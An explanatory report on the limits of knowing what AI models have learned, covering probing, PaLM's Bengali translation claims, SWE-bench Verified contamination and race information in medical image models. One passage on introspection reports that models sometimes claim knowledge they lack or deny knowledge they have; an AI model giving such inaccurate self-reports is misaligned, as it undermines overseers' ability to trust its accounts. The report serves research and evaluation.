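# How little is known about what deployed AI systems have learned, and what that means for trusting them

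## What it means for a model to have learned something, and why no one has a list

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. The best-known are large language models (LLMs), which underlie chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Other models read medical scans or generate pictures. All of them acquire facts, skills and associations from the material they train on. Developers choose that material and design the training procedure, but they do not write what the models learn and cannot print out a list of it afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

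The lack of a list causes practical problems. A hospital that buys a model needs to know what the model has learned about drug interactions. A novelist may wonder whether the same model can reproduce her book, and a man whose divorce was reported in the local paper may wonder whether it will mention the divorce.

### From text to weights

An LLM trains mainly on one task, predicting the next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Take the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The network receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The computation runs through the network's weights, also known as parameters: in current models, billions of numbers that determine how each layer of the network transforms the output of the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, and "Paris" is no likelier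 than "porridge". The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

For each weight, the gradient gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this process across the training data (the text, images or other material from which the model learns) and keeps the final weights. The model then contains numbers that make "Paris" a likely continuation, but no separate copy of the sentence about the tower.

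A database, by contrast, stores the same fact as a row, with "Eiffel Tower" in one column and "Paris" in the next. Its owner can look that row up, correct it, delete it or print it along with all the others. Some older AI systems, such as Cyc, an expert system of the 1980s, also drew on a store of explicit statements. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that a neural network has no such store and that its weights do not correspond one-to-one to facts or rules. Many weights contribute to the answer "Paris", and those same weights contribute to many other answers.

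### Encoded, recalled, used

In everyday talk, people say a model "knows" a fact when they could mean several different things. A fact is *encoded* when the weights contain it in some form, whether or not the model can state it. The model *recalls* the fact when it produces it on request. It *uses* the fact when the fact affects its output for the task at hand.

Suppose a model's weights link the Eiffel Tower to Paris. The fact is then encoded, even if the model has answered every question tried so far incorrectly. If a user asks where the tower is and the model answers "Paris", it has recalled the fact. If another user asks for a day's walk starting at the tower, without naming a city, and the model plans a route along the Seine because of the stored link, it has used the fact, possibly without writing the word "Paris". A model may also recall the fact without using it, giving the tower's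 location correctly when asked but including the Colosseum in Rome in the itinerary.

Recall shows in a model's output, but encoding often doesn't, so researchers look for it in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each input (unlike its weights, which normally stay fixed after training). They usually use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from activations. A researcher might feed a model the names of a few thousand landmarks, record the activations for each, label each record with the right country and train the probe on most of them. If the probe then picks the right country for the remaining landmarks, the activations contained information about the country. But the probe may have relied on a proxy, such as a French name, which is a decent clue that a landmark is in France whatever the model has learned about the building. The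 probe may also be flexible enough to fit almost anything, which researchers check by training it on random labels as well. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels means little. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records that researchers have often taken a low score to mean that the information is absent, but Barez and colleagues count that as a misuse, since the probe may simply be too weak.

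Even a good probe shows only that information is available. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change something inside the model and watch the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses this limit, while also noting that probes have recovered correct answers from models whose output was false. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023) describes a test of use. Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues trained a small language model on millions of Othello games written as lists of moves, with no picture of the board. A probe recovered the position of the pieces from the activations. The researchers then got much better evidence of use than the probe alone provided. When they altered the activations to flip a black piece to white, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

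Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "knowing". Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences, and it lacks the means to apply "true" and "false" as people who share a world do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar view from Goddu and colleagues, and a compromise from Yildirim and Paul, who grant models "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without grounded concepts behind them. Budding defends a stronger claim, using the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which falls between an explicitly stored rule and behaviour that merely happens to fit one. Its main requirement is that a single internal structure causes all the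 model's answers about, say, where the Eiffel Tower is, so that changing the structure changes all of those answers but not the answers about where the Brandenburg Gate is. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that LLMs can meet a weakened version of them, but calls the evidence preliminary and acknowledges that critics refuse to call states without concepts or beliefs "knowledge". On the related question of confidence, Keeling and Street, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), find it plausible that LLMs have degrees of confidence but think that current tests may fail to track them. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues polled about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that LLMs do not currently know things and 11% said that they do, compared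 with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. This report takes no side in the dispute and uses "knows" only to mean that a model encodes a fact. Claims that the model can recall or use the fact need their own evidence, and "knows" in this sense does not imply belief, understanding or awareness.

### Why nobody can draw up the list

The text used to train a large model is too long for any person to read. In 2023, Scientific American put the text behind such models at hundreds of gigabytes. A single hundred gigabytes of plain English is roughly 17 billion words, which would take about 127 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Software can search and filter text on that scale, but even a complete reading would not show what a model has learned, because a model does not retain everything and sometimes learns the wrong thing. Budding describes an image classifier that labelled horses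 correctly only because it had learned to recognise a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its good scores did not reveal the problem.

The way models store information makes it hard to read what they have learned from their weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments Budding analyses, tried to locate individual facts inside GPT-J, an early LLM. They corrupted its activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network. When they rewrote weights there to give a landmark a new location, the answers to paraphrased questions mostly changed too, and most unrelated facts survived. These results suggested that the fact was stored in those layers, but Hase and colleagues,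 who replicated the work, found that edits in other places succeeded about as well, and Barez and colleagues point out that a model can hold the same information redundantly in many components. The method also takes a great deal of effort and finds only facts that the researcher already had in mind, so it doesn't produce a catalogue of what the model has learned.

Questioning a model is easier, but the answers depend on wording. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. It said that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. By the strictest definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues compare, the model does not know that platypuses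 are mammals, because its answers contradict one another, but it does know by a looser definition that requires only mostly correct predictions. Wrong answers are inconclusive too. The philosopher Raphaël Millière asked GPT directly for the 83rd Fibonacci number and got a wrong answer, but the model gave the right one when he typed in a program that calculates it. Current models would probably pass all of these tests, but the same problem remains for rarer facts, where it is harder to guess which wording to try.

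Millière's example also suggests that the model worked the number out, which is another reason an index of the training data would not show everything a model has learned. Models generalise, so one that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is and which time zone Paris is in can give the time at the tower, even if no document in its training data does. Abilities also extend beyond the data in less predictable ways. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, told Scientific American that each time researchers tested for a new ability they could quantify, they found it. He was surely speaking loosely, but nobody can list abilities that no one has yet thought to test for.

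Experiments suggest that models can report some of what they have learned, but not reliably or completely enough to supply the list themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which models described rules they had learned only implicitly, and others in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. It also warns that similarity between models may explain some of this apparent self-knowledge. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), models can largely tell which questions they can answer, but when they give their confidence as a number, the numbers cluster at the high end. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found some accurate self-reports in its experiments, but notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)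 judges any such capacity narrow, unreliable and dependent on the experimental set-up. Barez and colleagues identify the most serious weakness for an inventory, which is that a self-report cannot establish that something is absent. If a model says it has no information about a certain person, a differently worded question may produce a different answer.

### Who can see what

How much anyone can learn with these methods depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can study a closed model only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

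| Who | What they can examine | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training data, weights, activations and the training process itself | The data is too large to read and the weights have no index |
| A researcher with an open-weight model | Weights and activations, including probes and edits | The developer may not have released the training data |
| A customer of a closed model | Inputs and outputs | No access to data, weights or activations |
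| A person whom the data describes | At most what a customer can | Often no sign that the data includes them at all |

Some developers disclose how their models were trained. The Pythia models, for instance, come with intermediate versions saved during training, and they learned from a public collection of text, the Pile. Commercial developers tend to disclose less. OpenAI did not disclose how it designed and trained GPT-4, and Scientific American reported that this was partly because of competition. A customer deciding whether to rely on such a system for a particular job therefore has only its outputs to go on. Test results can also go out of date. Barez and colleagues observe that if a developer updates the weights after a customer has tested the system, the results describe an earlier version.

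### What trust requires

Axios' 2025 column *Behind the Curtain* reports that AI companies do not deny that they cannot fully explain their models, but argue that nobody needs to understand a technology fully in order to trust it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more concerned; the column quotes him calling the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The companies' argument is correct but incomplete. People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, relying on experience of what it did at a certain dose for a certain complaint. Trust here means reliance that evidence supports for a stated use, so evidence that a model writes good walking tours does not justify letting it calculate doses for children.

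The evidence needed also depends on the use. A hospital pharmacist has to trust that the system has learned enough and can recall and use it, which can be tested on a large sample of realistic questions. The main danger is a misleading score. Barez and colleagues report that a single copy of a test in the training data, a problem known as contamination, can be enough to inflate the result. The man with the divorce has to trust that the system hasn't learned too much and won't reveal too much, which is much harder to support with tests. Even if a thousand prompts fail to bring out the story, the next one might. A fact that the model encodes but never recalls is useless to the pharmacist, but for the man it remains a risk, because someone may still find the wording that draws it out, and the model may meanwhile use it without stating it, as happened with Paris in the walking route example.

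## Google's claim that PaLM learned to translate Bengali untaught

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on artificial intelligence at Google. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator said that one Google program had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that after very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that people in the field call such systems a black box because they cannot fully explain why a system gives a particular answer.

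CBS did not name the program, but BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that underlay Google's chatbot Bard. At Google's developer conference the year before, Pichai (2022) had presented a demonstration in which PaLM received two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in both Bengali and English, and then new questions in Bengali. It correctly named the national song of Bangladesh, which Pichai found unsurprising because Bengali text would cover it. It also answered in Bengali when asked about popular pizza toppings in New York, which Bengali text is less likely to cover. Pichai told the audience that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences alongside their translations, and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate. The claim had some plausibility, since he also described a separate method,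 developed for Google Translate, that learns to translate a language without any direct translations.

After the broadcast, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, the data included about 200 million tokens of Bengali. Even at three tokens to a word, that is enough text for more than 600 full-length novels. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. When the interviewer asked why Google had released something it did not fully understand, Pichai had replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of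 AI Chatbots* reports that Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies do not release human minds on the public.

Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate between them, and that PaLM had learned to do so "on its own". This reply shows that the narrator's claim was wrong, but it doesn't settle Pichai's 2022 claim. Even if Google never set out to teach PaLM to translate, the training data may have included many translations, because web pages and books contain them.

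### Searching the training data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for those translations. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, and the team could search the training data itself. About half of that data was social media conversation, and most of the rest was web pages and books. No one could read it all, so the researchers alternated between software and reading:

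1. They first cut the data into units. PaLM trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens, and one block might hold the end of a French document and the start of an English one. The researchers split the blocks at document boundaries, so that such accidents would not count as bilingual text. They call each piece an instance.
2. A program then labelled the language of each token. An instance counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row in another language. (English had the higher bar because the program tended to see English where there was none.) This picked out 1.4% of instances.
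3. The researchers read 100 of the English–French ones. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 contained passages related in meaning, such as a summary in the other language. In 55 the two languages had nothing of the kind to do with each other: people switched language mid-conversation, or an English text cited a French title, or a web page happened to carry unrelated material. The remaining five were errors.
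4. Finally, they searched every bilingual instance for translated sentences. A second neural network, LaBSE, turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors in any language. For each sentence in the language with fewer sentences, the software found the nearest sentence in the other language and kept the pair if the two were close enough.

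Closeness here means cosine distance. For two vectors x and y,

distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Briakou and colleagues kept pairs with a distance below 0.6, then discarded some of these, such as pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

The search found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of instances. The paper reports a total of over 30 million pairs across 44 languages, although its figures for the separate languages add up to about 28 million. French had the most, with 6.6 million. The software found 43,046 pairs for Bengali, in 16,138 instances. Pichai's statement that PaLM had seen none was therefore almost certainly false.

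It is only "almost" because nobody checked the Bengali pairs by hand. The researchers read French, and they expect their tools to do worse on languages with less text. They tested the French pairs by training an ordinary translation system on them alone. It came within a point of a system trained on the same number of professionally used pairs. No such check exists for Bengali. Still, for Pichai to be right, all 43,046 pairs would have to be mistakes. The search also missed translations of single words and phrases, and translations between Bengali and languages other than English. Developers who filter training data to keep a subject out also rely on automatic searches, which can miss things in the same way.

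Google could also have guessed without this search that the data contained some Bengali translations. Across the 44 languages, the amount of text in a language correlated very strongly with the number of instances containing translations (r = 0.94), and the data included hundreds of thousands of Bengali documents.

### Whether the translations explain the ability

PaLM trained on translations, but that does not show that it learned to translate from them. To find out, the researchers removed the translations from the training data and measured the effect on output quality.

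They scored translations into English with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. It takes the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human version, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP penalises translations that are too short and otherwise equals 1. Suppose the human version is "The tower is in Paris" and the machine writes "The tower stands in Paris". Four of its five words match and so do two of its four two-word sequences, but no three-word sequence does, so the sentence scores zero even though it is a good translation. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over a whole test set, in this case 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. For scale, the ordinary French–English system scored 42 when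 trained on a standard collection of 41 million pairs.

Briakou and colleagues did not retrain PaLM. They trained small versions of it, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a sample with the same mixture of languages and translations. Then they trained them again after replacing the blocks that contained translation pairs, 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. These are the average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most data:

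| Parameters | Sample translations in the prompt | All data | Pairs removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 | 3.0 |

In the smaller model, half a percent of the data accounted for 59% of the score without sample translations and 40% with five. In the larger model, it accounted for a tenth or less. The larger model apparently made better use of weaker clues, such as names and cognates that languages share. Even a version trained only on English, plus any foreign text the language labeller had missed, scored 17.3 without sample translations. (The paper gives it 25.9 with five, but every figure in that column matches the one beside it, which looks like a copying error.) That version could translate only languages in Latin script, so its score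 does little to explain PaLM's ability to translate Bengali.

The trend favours Google's claim, because PaLM is 67 times the size of the larger test model, and if the effect kept shrinking, the pairs might have mattered little to it. But two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the 8-billion-parameter model had probably not trained for long enough. The experiments also don't show how much the pairs mattered for Bengali, which belongs to a group of 29 languages with little data. With five samples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 6.6 BLEU on that group with the pairs and 5.0 without them, so it could barely translate these languages in either case. PaLM scored 35.4 on Bengali. Nobody knows how much of that score came from the 43,046 pairs, and finding out would require training PaLM again without them.

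The same search also showed that earlier tests had underestimated PaLM. Researchers usually asked for a translation by labelling the text with the English names of the languages, so that a request for French ended in "French:". Among the pairs in the training data, the team found other labels too, including "Français:", the language's name for itself. They tried these labels on the full PaLM and scored the translations out of English with chrF, which compares sequences of one to six characters where BLEU compares words. That suits languages in which words take many endings, because a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. If P is the share of the machine's sequences that appear in the human version, and R the share of the human version's sequences that appear in the machine's,

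chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to R, and so penalises omissions more than additions.

Without sample translations, PaLM averaged 31.1 chrF when the prompt used the language's English label and 45.0 when it used the language's own name. For Bengali, the score rose from 27.8 to 43.5. Much of the problem with the English label was that PaLM answered in the wrong language. It used the right one 69% of the time with that label and 97% with the language's own name. Including five sample translations in the prompt eliminated the difference. So Google overstated its claim about where the ability came from, while the standard test, at least without samples, underestimated the ability.

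### When the test is in the training data

Someone who wants a Bengali letter translated may not care whether PaLM learned from translations, but exposure matters much more when the training data contains the test buyers use to judge a model. A company choosing an AI system to work on its software will probably look at benchmark scores, and for a time one of the most widely used benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 real problems from 12 public software projects written in Python. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix that passes a set of tests it cannot see.

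OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them came from the web framework Django, and its hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting anyway in its written reasoning and placed it in about the right release of Django. It had evidently trained on material about that release.

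To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the problem, the official fix and the tests, and it had up to 15 turns per problem to get the other model to reproduce details that the question had not supplied. One more model graded the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For certain problems, all three models reproduced the official fix or specific wording from the problem. Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that gave away most of the problem, and the fix was two short lines that a good programmer might guess. Gemini received only the problem's identification number and returned details of the description, the exact change and the line numbers, which is very hard to explain unless it had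 trained on them.

OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It inferred this from what the models wrote, and does not report searching any training data, including its own. It also does not report how many of the 500 problems were affected.

The audit also found that many of the tests were faulty, which gave a larger advantage to models that had seen the answers. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that was not in the description. A capable programmer would fail such a test, but a model trained on the official fix might pass. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The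 best published score was then 80.9%. A higher score near the top could therefore reflect better programming or better recall of the answers, and a buyer could not tell which. Recalling Django's release notes will not help a model with the buyer's own code, which is unlikely to be in the training data if it has never been public.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken too. OpenAI has also called for more tests that experts write privately. A buyer can do this on a small scale by trying candidate models on problems from its own unpublished code.

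### What outsiders can check now

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks them to name the large public datasets they used and list the websites from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10%. A summary that listed a large Bengali news site would have been enough to show that the narrator of *60 Minutes* was wrong, but not that Pichai was, because a list of websites does not reveal which pages carry translations. The summary also does not have to list individual documents, so a buyer could learn that a model was trained on GitHub, the site that hosts most public code, without learning whether the training data included the answers to a given test.

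Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, the average fell to 40 from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions. Buyers can use the index to see which companies are more open, but a company can earn credit for describing its data in detail without letting anyone search it.

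Outsiders can search a model's training data when its developer has released it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with that data. Using an index of trillions of tokens of text, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the more distinctive ones and shows the user the documents that contain them, within seconds. This can reveal that a suspiciously good answer repeats a web page. But a match does not prove that the model took the words from that page, since it might have produced a common phrase anyway, and the tool misses any source that the model has paraphrased or translated. It also can't search the training data of Claude, Gemini or GPT, which their developers have not released.

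## Medical image models and the patient's race

Even a developer who could examine every item of training data might not recognise what a model can learn from it. Radiologists have generally believed that an X-ray gives almost no clue to a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using images from Boston, Stanford and Emory University. The networks did this very well, and the researchers could not work out how.

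They measured performance by AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" (some papers write AUROC). For a network that scores X-rays by how likely the patient is to be Black, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient of another race, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(Black patient scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

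Suppose two Black patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one Black patient and one other patient. The Black patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The paper's summary gives an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals whose images the network had not trained on. The detailed results give a range of 0.914 to 0.983 for those X-rays, and the values of 0.99 come from networks tested on other patients from the hospital that supplied their training images. Either range is remarkable for a task that experts thought nearly impossible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a later paper from 2025, compares a recent chest X-ray model directly with radiologists and reports that the model picked up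 significantly more demographic information.

### The explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on some other difference between the groups. They measured how well each candidate difference predicted race without the image, and in several cases checked whether the networks could still predict race with that difference removed or held constant.

Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar build. Disease labels alone gave 0.61 at best, and the networks did about as well on X-rays with no recorded disease as they did overall. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Some studies have found that Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone is bright on an X-ray, so the researchers clipped the brightest pixels. The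 AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on the Boston images, although the researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

One result fits less well. A network trained on Boston X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, a large drop that the paper's main text does not discuss. The balanced sample may have been too small to train on, or disease may have contributed more than the labels suggest.

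The researchers also looked for the part of the image that models used to identify race. They divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference, and that models did nearly as well with most single squares as with the whole image. That rules out a hospital's marker in one corner as the explanation. Saliency maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced a network's output, did not help much either. Covering the highlighted areas lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

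The team also trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps broad patches of light and dark and removes edges and texture, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images could still predict race until the images were very blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images could do so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. When the team shrank the images to 4 × 4 pixels, the networks still did better than chance. Information about race therefore seems to be spread throughout the image, though Gichoya and colleagues concede that many small differences together might account for part of the networks' performance.

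Tissue slides carry similar information, though less of it. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, studied 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. A general-purpose pathology model turned small tiles of each slide into lists of numbers, and a second network learned to predict the patient's sex, age group and race from those numbers. The slides came from 25 organs, but the researchers used only 19 to predict sex, excluding organs such as the prostate and the ovary. The mean AUC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. For race, the AUC was highest for skin (0.793) and lowest for the pancreas (0.526). The average for race is not directly comparable with the X-ray results because the slide study used five racial categories, including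 a mixed "Other" group on which the network did little better than chance.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether other factors could explain the signal. Balancing the racial groups in training lowered the mean for race to 0.644. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses, grouped by the wording of their pathology reports, lowered it by about 0.012. When they trained networks within these diagnosis groups, the mean was only 0.594, but a control trained the same way without regard to diagnosis scored 0.607, so diagnosis explained little of the drop. The score for skin was still 0.728. Pigment is an obvious possible explanation, but doctors may also biopsy different conditions in different racial groups, and grouping by diagnosis would not fully correct for that.

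### Whether a disease model uses race

Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to detect race, whereas a hospital would normally buy a model that detects disease. Their experiments show that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a disease model encodes or uses this information. They nevertheless conclude that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". They base this on earlier studies that found racial gaps in the accuracy of X-ray models, but such gaps can have other causes. Chen and colleagues are more careful, and point out that neither the ability to predict race nor a gap in performance shows that a clinical model uses race.

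The worry behind the stronger claim is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that happens to predict the right answer in its training data but has no clinical basis. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark had learned a shortcut. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) mentions that models for detecting COVID-19 may have relied on markers printed on the X-rays. Race could become a shortcut if, for example, doctors had missed a disease more often in Black patients and the training labels repeated their mistakes.

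Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, set out to test for this. They report that Gichoya's team had also probed a disease model, by freezing everything except its last layer and training a new last layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and the team took this as a sign of risk. Glocker and colleagues tried the same probe on four networks, with these AUCs on the Stanford data:

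| What the network had trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The third network had trained on no medical images at all, so it cannot have learned to recognise race in X-rays. The probe still did as well on it as on the disease models. Information about race passes through the network whether or not the network has learned anything about it, and the probe then learns to pick it out. (Other interpretability methods produce false positives too.)

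Even a disease model that does encode race need not use it. Suppose a model computes two features of each X-ray, x₁ and x₂, and that

disease score = x₁ + x₂

race signal = x₁ − x₂

A probe can recover the race signal perfectly because it can weight the features in any way that works. But a patient with feature values of 3 and 1 has the opposite race signal from a patient with values of 1 and 3, and both have the same disease score. Glocker and colleagues therefore regard a successful probe as necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a model uses race.

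In one of three further tests, they re-examined the gaps in performance. On the Boston data, the model wrongly labelled 25% of Black patients' X-rays that did have a finding as "no finding", compared with 19% for White patients. But the Black patients were younger on average and more often had clear X-rays, which could affect the error rates. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease, the figures became 21% and 20%. On the Stanford data, the gap in this error disappeared. These differences between the groups explain most of the gap, but the error rates for the hospital's actual patients would still be 25% and 19%. Even after resampling, the Stanford model detected 72% of Black patients' cases of pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, compared with 78% of White patients' cases.

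In another test, the researchers trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, reasoning that if race helped to predict disease, the extra training might improve disease detection. It made almost no difference. The ordinary model seems to have learned less about race than the combined network, since the probe's average AUC for reading race from it was about 0.17 lower than the combined network's. The ordinary model having already picked up race therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

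Finally, Glocker and colleagues inspected the features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. In the combined network, disease lay mostly along one direction and race along others at right angles to it, much like the sum and the difference in the example above. In the ordinary disease model they saw no grouping by race, but statistical tests found that the output for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients. They conclude that they have no strong evidence that the models use race, but may have missed weak effects.

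None of these tests altered a finished model's race information to see whether its diagnoses changed, as the Othello researchers did with the board. Yang, Zhang and colleagues came closer in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained thousands of models on the Boston data and found that the better a probe could read race from a model's features, the larger the model's racial gap in missed pleural effusions tended to be (R = 0.71). Some of their training methods penalised a model whenever a second network could read the patient's group from its features, and these methods could shrink the gaps between groups with little loss of AUC. Yang and colleagues take this to confirm that medical models use demographic shortcuts. It is better evidence than a probe alone, but the penalty affects the whole network and may remove other differences between the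 groups along with race.

### One threshold for every patient

Some gaps may have a simpler cause, which is that the model's scores run higher for one group than for another. A disease model gives each X-ray a score, and the hospital treats scores above a threshold as positive. Suppose the model scores every patient in one group 0.1 higher than similar patients in another. The ranking within each group is the same, so each group's AUC is too, but more patients in the first group cross the threshold. The model will detect more of their disease and also raise more false alarms.

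Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in most of the chest X-ray models they tested. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on the image features from each of nine publicly available networks, which made 117 models. On the Boston data, none of the models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 showed one in their false alarm rate. In the median model, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the fewest. On the Stanford data, 54 models showed a significant difference in false alarm rate, and the median gap was 6 per 100. A group with fewer false alarms could also have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical false alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White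 patients, but the models typically detected only 50% of the Hispanic patients' findings, compared with 70% for White patients.

The researchers repeated the test with a network that had random weights, and the gaps were about as large. So the gaps do not depend on anything the feature network has learned. The classifiers on top could still have used race, since some information about race passes through a network with random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals look at the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test whether separate thresholds work.

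### Whether good results are enough

If a hospital can find and correct a gap from error rates alone, it may not need to know what the model has learned. The ethicist Alex John London argued for this view in general in 2019. Besides citing drugs such as aspirin, he pointed out that convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. For many years surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. London called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" and concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation.

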